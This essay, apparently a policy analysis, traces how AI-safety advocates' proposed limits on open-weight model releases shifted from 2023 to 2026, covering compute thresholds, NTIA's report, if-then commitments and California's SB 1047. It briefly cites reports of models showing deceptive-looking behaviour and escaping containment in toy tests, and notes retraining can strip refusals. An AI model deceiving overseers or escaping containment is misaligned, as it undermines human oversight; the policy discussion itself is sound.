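Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, replied that probably none of the current models could cause a catastrophe. He wanted a legal definition wide enough to include any model that might, so that officials had the power to refuse it. He expected them to approve clearly harmless models quickly. He said he had chosen 70 percent because Llama 2, the best open model, scored 68.9, and there was little point in regulating anything weaker when people could use Llama 2 instead. Models above that level, he added, might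 plausibly be developed into something dangerous. If better open models came out before the law passed, the group could raise the threshold.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it makes accepting existing models almost automatic, because the limit sits just above whatever anyone can already download and rises with each new release. Larsen gave up little by accepting Llama 2, since nobody could take it back and he could remain just as worried about it. His limit would still have restricted open developers severely, because it came just before the next improvement they were planning.

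Larsen changed the proposal in response. He dropped the limit on training data, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would only have to report what they were doing. He also reworded the claim about who would be affected to include people working with the large labs' models. But he still thought releasing models at the current frontier was dangerous, and wrote that he wanted to prevent "future extensions of the bar".

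Another participant in the discussion explained why a compute threshold that looks absurdly low might still appeal to someone worried about catastrophe. Suppose that training with 10^27 FLOP would produce a dangerous model using today's methods, and that better methods halve the compute required every year. After ten years the same model would need only

10^27 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

A fixed threshold that works for the whole decade has to be set at 10^24 now, even though models of that size are harmless today. The commenter suggested starting higher and lowering the threshold each year, perhaps by half. That would exempt more of today's models, but the limit would get stricter on a schedule, whereas one critic of restrictions had wanted limits that rise by default.

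By January 2024 the Center for AI Policy had changed its threshold. 1a3orn cites an interview in which the group put models above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or above 85 percent on MMLU, in a high-risk category, with an explicit ban on releasing their weights. Llama 2 70B had used a little over a quarter of that compute, so it was now below the compute threshold, while Falcon 180B was above it. 1a3orn objected that the MMLU limit would keep open models below GPT-4's level, which they seemed likely to reach that year anyway.

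The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a complete bill in April, with a new federal agency, permits and criminal penalties. The blogger thezvi, who favours strict rules for the most capable models, reviewed it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the "low-concern" tier, which carried no restrictions. Llama 2 70B would have qualified because its training compute was about 16 percent below that threshold, and a separate clause protected existing systems in any case.

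Developers of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would have had to register their training plans, test every month, and stop training if the model reached 80 percent on any of several benchmarks. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released nine days after the bill came out, would have started in this tier. The next tier up, for "high-concern" systems, would have required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A model could enter that tier by having a dangerous capability or just by being "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

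The bill did not prohibit open release of high-concern models. It exempted open-source applicants from fees and told officials to weigh the benefits of openness fairly and not to decide automatically. But officials would also judge whether the developer could trace the model's use, prevent risky modifications and shut it down. thezvi judged that an open-weight model would utterly fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. He concluded that officials who took the bill seriously could not give such a model a permit, and he thought that was correct. thezvi supported the rules, yet he reached the same conclusion about this bill as 1a3orn, a critic, had reached about the earlier proposals.

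The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* rejected the broader complaint that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users. This fits thezvi's reading, since the bill didn't require projects in the lowest tier to do so. It left small open models alone but would have made open models at the frontier nearly unworkable.

He also noticed that the agency had to review the thresholds for high-concern systems every year and fix any that were inadequate, but did not have to relax any that had become unnecessary. He wanted the review to do both. In this draft, the Center for AI Policy accepted Llama 2 but agreed to little limit on what the agency could restrict next.

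### The Carnegie statement

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, invited experts with differing views to Bellagio, Italy, for several days of discussion. Bateman, Baer and 16 colleagues (2024) published the results in July as *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. They thought the debate could no longer be accurately described as a fight between rigid "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps.

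The signatories included Polina Zvyagina, a policy director at Meta, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open models. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic and Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind came from companies that keep their most capable models closed. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper on the risks of open release, and Helen Toner of CSET also signed, but nobody from the organisations on 1a3orn's list did.

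Their main finding about past releases was that they had no compelling evidence of any major AI company releasing an open model that, in retrospect, it clearly should not have. They called this judgement "tentative at best", because nobody yet had a good way to assess a model's overall effects. They also allowed that small models, some of which people build specifically to cause harm, might turn out to be worse.

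This wording is easier to sign than it may appear, because someone who thinks Meta probably should have kept Llama 2 closed can still agree that the evidence is not compelling and the mistake not clear. By signing, that person gives up Llama 2 as an example of a release that went wrong. The finding also counts against forecasts like Ladish's, though not decisively, since losses from fraud and hacking are spread over many victims and are hard to trace to one model.

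It does not prove that the 2023 limits were unreasonable when people proposed them, either. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and has no fire has not necessarily made a mistake. But most of the proposals on 1a3orn's list would have stopped or delayed releases that a mixed group of experts later could not say were clearly wrong, so anyone proposing a similar limit afterwards had to explain what would be different next time.

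Bateman and colleagues still thought that models with particularly advanced or harmful capabilities could warrant more restrictive release. They mostly had future models in mind, but thought a few existing ones might already qualify. They recommended "precautionary friction" for these models, meaning release in stages or controlled access for outsiders before the weights are published. They wanted many frontier models to go through some of this before an open release.

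That was a concession from the open side, because a Meta policy director and Hugging Face's head of policy had endorsed the view that some models should not go straight to open release. Critics say this is the part of the dispute that really matters. But the statement was not binding. It described its points as "not commitments for action by the authors or their organizations", and it left where to draw the lines in specific cases as the major policy question still to settle. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open model from a major American company, on the day Carnegie published the statement.

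The signatories also listed 17 open questions, including whether better testing could ever settle where danger begins. Some hoped that tests would show how close a model was to a specified danger zone, while others expected people to keep disputing where the zone was. If the second group is right, an agreement to restrict "some future models" is worth much less to an advocate, because people will next argue about whether any particular model is one of them. In its 2026 review, *Beyond the Binary* still found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly.

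### What NTIA decided and what would change its mind

A week after the Carnegie statement, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report on open weights that President Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. "Dual-use" here refers to models that could also pose serious risks to security or public safety. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting the availability of weights and simply accepting or promoting openness, but chose to monitor the risks while building the capacity to respond.

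The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that point, and too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It added that a prohibition would make the missing evidence harder to collect, because researchers would have fewer open models to study.

NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes that officials monitor each risk by choosing one or more indicators, setting a threshold for each, and preparing possible responses. For the risk that models could help people make biological weapons, an indicator might be a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge, or how easily people could buy the necessary materials. When an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider acting.

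A warning about a dangerous model only helps if it comes before the model's weights are released. NTIA's solution was to test closed models that were ahead of the best open ones. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have until open models caught up to decide what to do. The agency called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. A runway of three or four months would be short for an agency that has to evaluate the evidence, consult lawyers and write a rule.

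NTIA would consider intervening once the thresholds showed that marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Restrictions on the weights "should require significant evidence of risk", because they would heavily burden open developers. Such restrictions could include requiring a licence before release, limiting public access to a hosted service, or ordering websites to take restricted weights down. Officials would also have to consider whether another measure, such as controlling the physical materials for a weapon, would work better.

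Unlike the 2023 proposals, NTIA's approach put the burden of proof on the government, which had to show that a release would do substantially more harm than good. Under The Future Society's tiers, as 1a3orn describes them, a developer above the line had to satisfy demanding duties whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous. NTIA's approach therefore allowed a release to go ahead if the evidence was poor, when the earlier proposals would have held it back.

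The agency was also wary of the numbers those proposals relied on. The executive order's definition of a dual-use model included having tens of billions of parameters. Llama 3 8B has too few to qualify, yet it beat Llama 2 70B, which has enough, on several benchmarks. A parameter limit would therefore catch the weaker model and miss the stronger one. Meta used roughly the same amount of compute for both, so a compute limit would do better in this example, but it would still treat them as equals. NTIA accepted compute only as a rough first step for finding models that deserve a closer look.

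The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) had urged NTIA to address risks before developers deploy or release their systems. It argued that there was no reliable method for determining a system's capabilities before training, "or even for ruling out capabilities after training". If that is right, nobody can be sure that a model is below a danger threshold, and waiting for evidence of danger may mean acting too late. MIRI's objection applies to any support for open models that depends on their being below such a threshold.

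Supporters of open models had more reason to be pleased with NTIA's report, because developers could keep releasing weights without a new federal restriction. *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), from New America's Open Technology Institute, welcomed the agency's broad approach. It was less certain how long developers would remain free of new restrictions. NTIA admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases, and it recommended keeping further government action possible. It also said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks, so the evidence that might justify a restriction, or rule one out, might not be collected.

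### How far each side moved

The Center for AI Safety made the largest numerical change. In 2024 its political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the 2023 comment. The Center had expected to update its limit as training methods improved, which 1a3orn took to mean lowering it. The new threshold was instead high enough that every model in the table fell below it.

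We can infer less from the change about what the Center gave up. If it still believed in 2024 that models like Llama 2 needed the 2023 requirements, it made a large sacrifice to get a bill that might pass, but it may only have dropped a limit it no longer wanted after a year of Llama 2. Open developers gained the same freedom whatever the Center's reason.

The Center for AI Policy changed its position less. It had wanted to require a licence for models like Llama 2, but later proposed leaving them alone. For most of the next generation, it replaced the licence it had proposed with registration and monthly tests. Its position on frontier models hardly changed, since open ones would still have needed permits they were unlikely to get. PauseAI did not change its position at all, and its figure of 1 billion parameters was still on its website in May 2026.

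The Carnegie signatories are harder to count as having changed position, because those with safety concerns do not appear to have wanted the 2023 limits in the first place. Seger's signature was useful evidence that someone could be seriously concerned about future models and still accept current ones, but it did not withdraw a demand. NTIA, a government agency, weighed the arguments and decided against restrictions for the time being. Its report was not a concession by advocates, because those who had wanted restrictions, including MIRI, did not agree to the decision.

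By 2024, the groups that changed their position gave up almost nothing by accepting Llama 2, because its weights had been out for a year. They gave up more by dropping limits that would have stopped its successors. If 1a3orn was right about its effect, a rule at 10^23 FLOP would have kept both Llama 3 8B and the 405-billion-parameter model from ordinary users. Under the April 2024 bill, the smaller model would have faced no restrictions, while the larger would have needed at least registration and monthly testing, and permits if officials judged it to be near the frontier.

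## If-then commitments as a way to make the support binding

Several safety groups raised their limits in 2023 and 2024, and they could have lowered them just as freely. An advocate can give up some of that freedom by announcing in advance what evidence would count against a release, who will collect it, and what happens if none is found. Such support can require the advocate to sacrifice something they care about. It also gives developers something to plan around and rules out demands the advocate might otherwise make later.

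Promises like this already exist, though companies wrote most of them about their own closed models. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it in a September 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a developer's model has a stated ability, the developer delays release, or even further training, until stated precautions are in place. Karnofsky thought, as Marks had, that such commitments might appeal to people who disagree about the future.

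### From a dangerous ability to a precaution

The article's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky imagines it advising someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the dangerous ability, which he calls a tripwire, if it gives that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests more than 10 percent as a substantial chance but doesn't settle how much damage is catastrophic.

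In an ideal test, a group of such people would try to make the weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried with only search engines and textbooks. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers could instead set tasks that are about as hard but involve a harmless pathogen, although this is still slow and expensive. They could also replace the model with a human expert whom half the participants can consult by text chat. This shows where novices get stuck, though it doesn't measure any particular model. Researchers can then turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The cheapest tests, and the most common in 2024, check how well a model answers questions about biology and chemistry.

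These cheap tests are easier than helping someone make a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to manage the harder task. A model that does well might still be useless to a terrorist, and the developer needs a harder test to find out.

Models also improve between tests, so the precaution should take effect before a model reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky calls the margin between the two a buffer and cites Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would flag a model at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a model was just below that level when tested, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

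This reasoning doesn't carry over to an open-weight model, because a later test can't stop people from using weights they already have. The buffer has to cover everything people will learn to do with the weights for as long as the model is worth using. Suppose, for illustration, that better retraining and software double effective compute every year. A sixfold buffer would then last about two years and seven months. Advocates therefore have a good reason to want a larger buffer for open models. But a larger buffer also means a lower limit on how capable a released model can be, and unless an advocate states the buffer's size beforehand, a developer can't tell whether the advocate is being cautious or is hostile to open models.

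When a closed model reaches the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. Publishing the weights fails both requirements, so an open-weight developer's only remaining precaution is to withhold them.

Karnofsky stops short of recommending that. In a brief passage on open models, he sees "a case" for a rule that no model with the weapons ability may have its weights released, but he adds that some catastrophic risks might justify tighter security for closed models without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits. The same precaution sacrifices less with a closed model, because its customers can still use it, whereas withholding an open model takes it away from everyone. He calls it an open question whether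 any particular if-then commitment suits open models. An advocate can therefore use his method but can't cite him as having shown that the tripwire for closed models is also the right danger threshold for open ones.

He did think the method could move people on from arguing about whether open models are good or bad. Some developers of open models had shown interest. Meta's representatives had said that the company would not release weights in every case and was working on "no-go lines", and Meta and Mistral had promised, along with 14 other companies, to write similar safety policies.

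### What a binding statement needs

Saying "We support safe open models" doesn't commit an advocate to anything, because the advocate decides what counts as safe. To be binding, the statement has to specify an ability, a test for it, who other than the advocate will run the test, what happens by default if the results are unclear, and how the limit can be raised as well as lowered.

The commitment should name a specific thing people could do with the model, such as making a nerve agent, because an advocate could later reinterpret a vague term like "serious risk." Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. An advocate who commits to a threshold for weapons may therefore have to leave fraud and harassment to ordinary law enforcement.

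The advocate should also set the passing score before anyone runs the test. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI measured how well it handled laboratory troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone worried about biological weapons could find this alarming because open models had nearly caught up with closed ones, while someone else could find it reassuring because the release added little to what people could already download. A limit announced beforehand would have settled which interpretation to use.

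OpenAI judged its own model against its own policy. *Beyond the Binary* approved of the company's plan to test before release but noted that the plan was voluntary and had no outside oversight. Neither developers nor advocates who dislike open release should do the testing alone, because developers have a reason to find no danger and the advocates have a reason to find some. The tester also needs the model's weights to run the extra tests for hostile fine-tuning that Bengio and colleagues call for.

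The hardest part to agree on is probably the default when results are unclear. Releasing the model in those cases will make some mistakes permanent, but withholding it would let an opponent of open models block a release by asking for another study.

*Beyond the Binary* contains a good example of a vague statement. It assures readers that developers need not withdraw existing models, because "many may still be considered low-risk under a credible standard". Nobody could use this to work out which models are acceptable. An organisation that wanted to bind itself might write something like this instead, with invented numbers:

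> We will not oppose the release of an open-weight model unless it gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. A government testing institute will decide whether it does within 90 days, using copies of the model that it has retrained to remove refusals. If the model does worse than biology students on a written test of laboratory problems, we will accept its release at once. Otherwise the institute will give the model to 50 people with no training in biology, give another 50 only a search engine and existing models, and set both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks. We will oppose release if at least five people with the model succeed and their group clearly outperforms the other. If the result is unclear, the institute may repeat the trial once. If it is still unclear, we will accept release. The institute will review the limit every year and may raise or lower it,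 and we will accept its decision.

The first sentence is a larger concession than it seems, because the organisation can no longer oppose a model for being good at hacking. Many advocates would want to add a condition for that, but every condition they add makes the promise less useful to a developer. Ninety days may also be too short for laboratory work, yet a much longer trial would take up the whole three or four months by which open models trail closed ones.

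Some advocates will find the default unacceptable because it allows the release of a model that might cause mass deaths after two inconclusive trials. They can reverse the default and still have a more useful statement than the original, because the written test would clear weaker models quickly. But a developer whose model is near the limit would then have good reason to value the promise less.

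### Raising the limit as defences improve

Compute thresholds that fall every year appeal to advocates because training methods keep improving. Defences also improve, and Marks used this in *Thoughts on open source AI* to argue against any permanent limit. He imagined people colonising Mars in 2100 with the help of a superintelligent, well-behaved AI, and asked whether releasing the weights of GPT-5 would still be a catastrophic risk.

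Marks thought many advocates reason too quickly from today's world. They notice that some level of ability would be disastrous if everyone had it now, predict that somebody will eventually release a model that has it, and conclude that governments should ban open release. But when somebody first tries to release such a model, better closed models will probably exist, and defenders may be using them to catch the attacks it enables.

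His optimism depended on the best open model trailing the best closed one by about two years. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, when he judged Llama 2 slightly worse than an OpenAI model that was already 20 months old. A lag of three or four months gives defenders much less time to use the better model. Limits should still rise as defences improve, but there is now less reason to expect the defences to be ready by the release date.

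Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, adopted the same principle in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They assess the danger of a model by considering what people could do with a modified version, who might misuse it and in what settings. The model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds society's capacity to withstand the harm, so an ability that is unacceptable this year could be acceptable later. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or cut them off.

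But Concordia and Z.ai want developers to reach this decision by "holistic judgment", without a separate test for each factor. An advocate could agree to that and then say every year that society isn't resilient enough yet. A firmer rule would name the events that would raise the limit. For example, if governments required every DNA synthesis company to screen its customers and their orders, advice on building a virus would be less dangerous than it is today. Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on materials could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

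A fixed disclosure period is even simpler, because nobody has to judge whether society is ready. Ngo proposed one in *Some thoughts on open-source AI* (2024). People would get access to the model, perhaps through the developer's own service, and build it into their defences before the developer published the weights.

Commey models what such a period has to achieve. A selected group of defenders must finish installing their protection before the public release, and also before sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

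μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes λ is 0.95. If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2, and a 90-day period succeeds about 35 percent of the time, a six-month period about 52 percent, and a one-year period about 64 percent. Waiting forever would raise this only to 68 percent, because after a year there is a 95 percent chance that either the defenders or the attackers have already succeeded.

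On these numbers, Ngo's fixed period gives up little protection against capable attackers compared with Marks's open-ended one. But every extra month of secrecy delays opportunists, so an advocate who accepts a fixed period concedes some protection against ordinary criminals.

### What to do when tests are inconclusive

MIRI told NTIA that nobody can reliably rule out that a model has a given ability, even after training it, and Karnofsky concedes that fully ruling this out will probably never be possible. He also expects that some people who think the risks are huge and imminent will never find if-then commitments cautious enough.

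A commitment can work with less than proof, though. Karnofsky's tripwire is a success rate of about 10 percent, and a trial can give good evidence that a model falls short of a particular rate. If novices with the model really succeeded 10 percent of the time, the chance that 29 of them in a row would fail is

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047,

or a little under 5 percent. A trial in which 29 people all fail is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 people, all of whom must fail. That matters for a model that anyone can download, since 1,000 attempts at a 1 percent success rate would produce about ten weapons.

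The trial's other weakness is that it covers only the best version of the model that the tester managed to build, and adding participants can't fix that. Concordia and Z.ai recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, its tools or the way it is released. These tests are useful for the next release, but the developer still can't recall a model it has already released.

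Partial release can reduce how much both sides lose when a result is unclear. The tiers in *Beyond the Binary* could keep most models open to everyone. For a model above the safety threshold that would clearly benefit science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares health data only with approved scientists. Other researchers could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no tier is safe enough, the developer would not release the model. Z.ai tried something similar in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

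With these options, a tester who can't tell whether a model is safe doesn't have to choose between publishing the weights and withholding them. But the middle tiers are more useful to some people than to others. A sandbox might give a university most of what it wants, but it doesn't help a law firm that needs to keep documents on its own computers. Verified downloads also depend on every recipient keeping the file safe, because a single leak would make the weights public.

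*Beyond the Binary* also doesn't set the "concrete, testable safety criteria" it calls for, and proposes that government safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests. It allows the limits to rise, since better ways of tracing models might one day make more capable ones safe to release, but its default is refusal. An advocate who endorses the scheme as written has agreed to a procedure, and won't know how much that concedes until the institutes set the thresholds.

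### Whether asking for evidence means waiting too long

Some advocates object to waiting for evidence at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and in 2024 the investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks.

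They argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them, and the effects of AI on society are hard to study in a laboratory. There is also no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those flights. The Carnegie signatories reported in 2024 that no release had clearly been a mistake. This is reassuring about the models they had seen, but much less so about the first model that can help with a weapon.

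The comparison with tobacco is unfair to some of the people it covers. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry was denying it. Someone who asks for evidence about open-weight models may be asking for something that doesn't exist yet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell themselves warn against treating everyone who makes this demand as one camp.

They answer by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requirements such as registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.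 They list 15 measures that governments could adopt before people agree on how dangerous AI is.

A rule against releasing weights is clearly substantive, so by this standard supporters of open models may reasonably ask for evidence before accepting one. They have a much weaker case for refusing the tests that would supply that evidence. An if-then commitment fits this distinction because developers test their models now and accept a limit only if the tests reveal a danger.

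However, Casper and colleagues make the process rules sound lighter than they would be for open developers. One of their 15 measures would require developers to monitor how people use their systems and regularly report on it. They answer the complaint that the list is too burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the hardest things on it, but those companies sell access to closed models. For an open-weight developer, a strict duty to monitor use could prevent release as effectively as a ban. Concordia and Z.ai are more careful about this, and ask only for simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier.

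Critics also fear that testing rules will lead to bans later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information from testing persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. The reply is convincing only if policymakers can also loosen a limit in response to good results.

### When the condition is met and nobody acts

An if-then commitment also fails if whoever made it carries on as before once the dangerous ability arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, describes a commitment that a worried person might have written in 2020. AI companies would have to pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had some ability to carry out tasks on its own as an agent. The post points out that models have since done all of these things or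 come close. It calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on precautions and companies have put them in place, and argues that people should act when a system "looks potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous".

Nobody had made this commitment, so nobody broke it, and it is easy to choose conditions for 2020 in hindsight. The conditions are also very loose. For example, "some degree of agentic capabilities" would cover a program that books a restaurant table. Supporters of open models could fairly read the post as a warning that sincere people would have set the limit far too low, which is a good reason to insist that limits can be raised.

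The post is more persuasive about how people get used to new AI abilities. Each one seems ordinary by the time it arrives, and a condition that sounded alarming in 2020 sounds quaint a few years later. People may relax because they have learned that an ability is harmless, or only because it arrived gradually. A dated, public commitment doesn't reveal which reason applies, but it does oblige the people who made it to explain why they changed their minds.

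Anthropic's own policy is a harder case because the company had actually made the promise. Anthropic says its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy rested on "conditional, or if-then, commitments", but it replaced the policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, had pushed for the change and now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

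GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) sets out the company's two main reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so burdensome.

The argument about competitors is a serious problem for any developer that promises to withhold its weights. *Beyond the Binary* describes how in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 for a potentially high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek released a downloadable model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Only a law or a wide agreement could have stopped that release. The argument applies much less to advocates, because an organisation that has said it won't oppose a model that passes the test can keep its word whatever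 other organisations do.

Advocates, like companies, have an incentive to misreport, but in the opposite direction. A company loses money if it finds that its model is dangerous, whereas an advocate who regrets a promise is released from it if the tester finds danger. So the advocate shouldn't do the testing or be the only one who chooses the tester.

An advocate can also rewrite a promise, as Anthropic did. No court will enforce the old version, but the advocate's reputation suffers. Part of the damage to Anthropic's reputation was an article in which thezvi, who shares many of its worries about AI, asked how far the company had broken its word. He could ask this because the old policy was specific enough for readers to compare it with the new one.

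## Laws that leave weaker open models alone

Advocates can make their support for weaker open models much harder to withdraw by helping to write it into law. Changing a statute takes a vote, whereas an organisation can rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did. Legislators also have to settle points that a public statement can leave vague, such as where the limit lies, what a developer above it must do, and who may change it.

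California nearly enacted a law of this kind in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. He substantially amended the bill before the legislature passed it in August, partly to answer complaints from open-model developers.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time, was well below the compute threshold.

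A developer above the limit had to protect the model against theft, publish a safety plan, test the model before release and, from 2026, pay for a yearly outside audit. The central rule barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

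The bill also contained a test of marginal risk. Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Information from other covered models didn't qualify as available elsewhere, so a developer couldn't defend a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's earlier, equally dangerous one. This would have partly stabilized the baseline, which Özcan and colleagues called a moving target, but information that smaller open models already gave out would still have qualified.

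Some provisions dealt with problems particular to open weights. Every developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, which would be impossible with published weights if the duty included other people's copies. The final text limited the duty to training and to copies the developer controls. Meta would have had to be able to switch off a covered model on its own machines, but not on a hobbyist's. Cloud companies separately had to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but few users of open models rent that much.

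Retraining raised the harder question of who is responsible for a modified copy. In June, Wiener announced that a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had retrained with more than 25 percent of the original compute. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) showed that this exemption would rarely help. Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2, needed only about 0.03 percent as much training as the original, yet its answers about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang are completely different from Qwen's.

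The final bill used fixed amounts instead. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Retraining the smallest covered model as lightly as Dolphin's makers retrained Qwen would take

0.0003 × 10^26 = 3 × 10^22 operations,

a thousandth of the amount that would shift responsibility. This was a valuable concession to the thousands of people who retrain open models, since hardly any of them spend $10 million. It was worth much less to a company like Meta, which would have had to consider what all those people might do.

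The bill doesn't make it entirely clear how far Meta would have had to consider it. Read literally, its definition of a derivative includes a retrained copy only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which excludes cheaply retrained copies like Dolphin. But the safety plan had to explain how the developer tested for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, so a developer could hardly have ignored them.

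### Whether the next release could have gone ahead

In an open letter that Howard quotes, Wiener promised that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements at all". Developers training models "more powerful than any released today" would have to test for a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found one. The bill thus applied the position of supporting open models below a threshold, and Howard objected to how it treated models above that threshold.

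Howard argued that a language model is a general-purpose tool that anyone can quickly adapt to any purpose. If developers have to show that such a tool is safe before releasing it, they can't release it at all, and only closed models will be available above the limit. A company can build safeguards into a service it runs, but Howard saw no equivalent for a file of model weights. He wanted the law to regulate deployment, the use of a model in a working product, and not the publication of weights. He later added that, according to a California legislative committee, the original drafters of the definitions had also meant to regulate systems. The final bill still applied to models.

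His example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Dolphin's makers changed how Qwen answered certain questions, which is different from teaching it to do something it couldn't do before. A few hours of retraining can remove a model's refusals, but it is much less likely to turn a model with a poor grasp of virology into an expert. Under the final bill, a developer could have removed the refusals from its own copy, tested that copy for critical harms, and released the model if the copy was no real help in causing any of them.

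Howard was right about models that do have a dangerous ability. Their developers couldn't have relied on refusals, because users would remove them, so Wiener's "reasonable safeguards" offered them very little. Unless they had filtered the dangerous material out of the training data, they would probably have had to keep the weights private.

Andrew Ng also wanted lawmakers to regulate applications. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The final bill was narrower than this suggests. It required developers to take reasonable care over catastrophic harms and did not make them liable for every misuse. Regulating applications also does little to stop someone building a weapon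 at home, because that person won't apply for approval.

His second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024), makes a better argument. A team might take precautions it sincerely considers reasonable, and a jury might disagree several years later, after opinion about AI has shifted. Ng thought some developers would respond by not releasing their best models. The draft he read also made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a requirement the final bill dropped. The problem of hindsight remained, and it was worse for open developers, who can't add safeguards to copies that people already have.

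California never enforced the bill, but we can estimate which later models it would have covered. Many leading open models since 2024 use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. The usual estimate of training compute then counts only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

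6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same calculation gives these figures for other well-known open-weight models:

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
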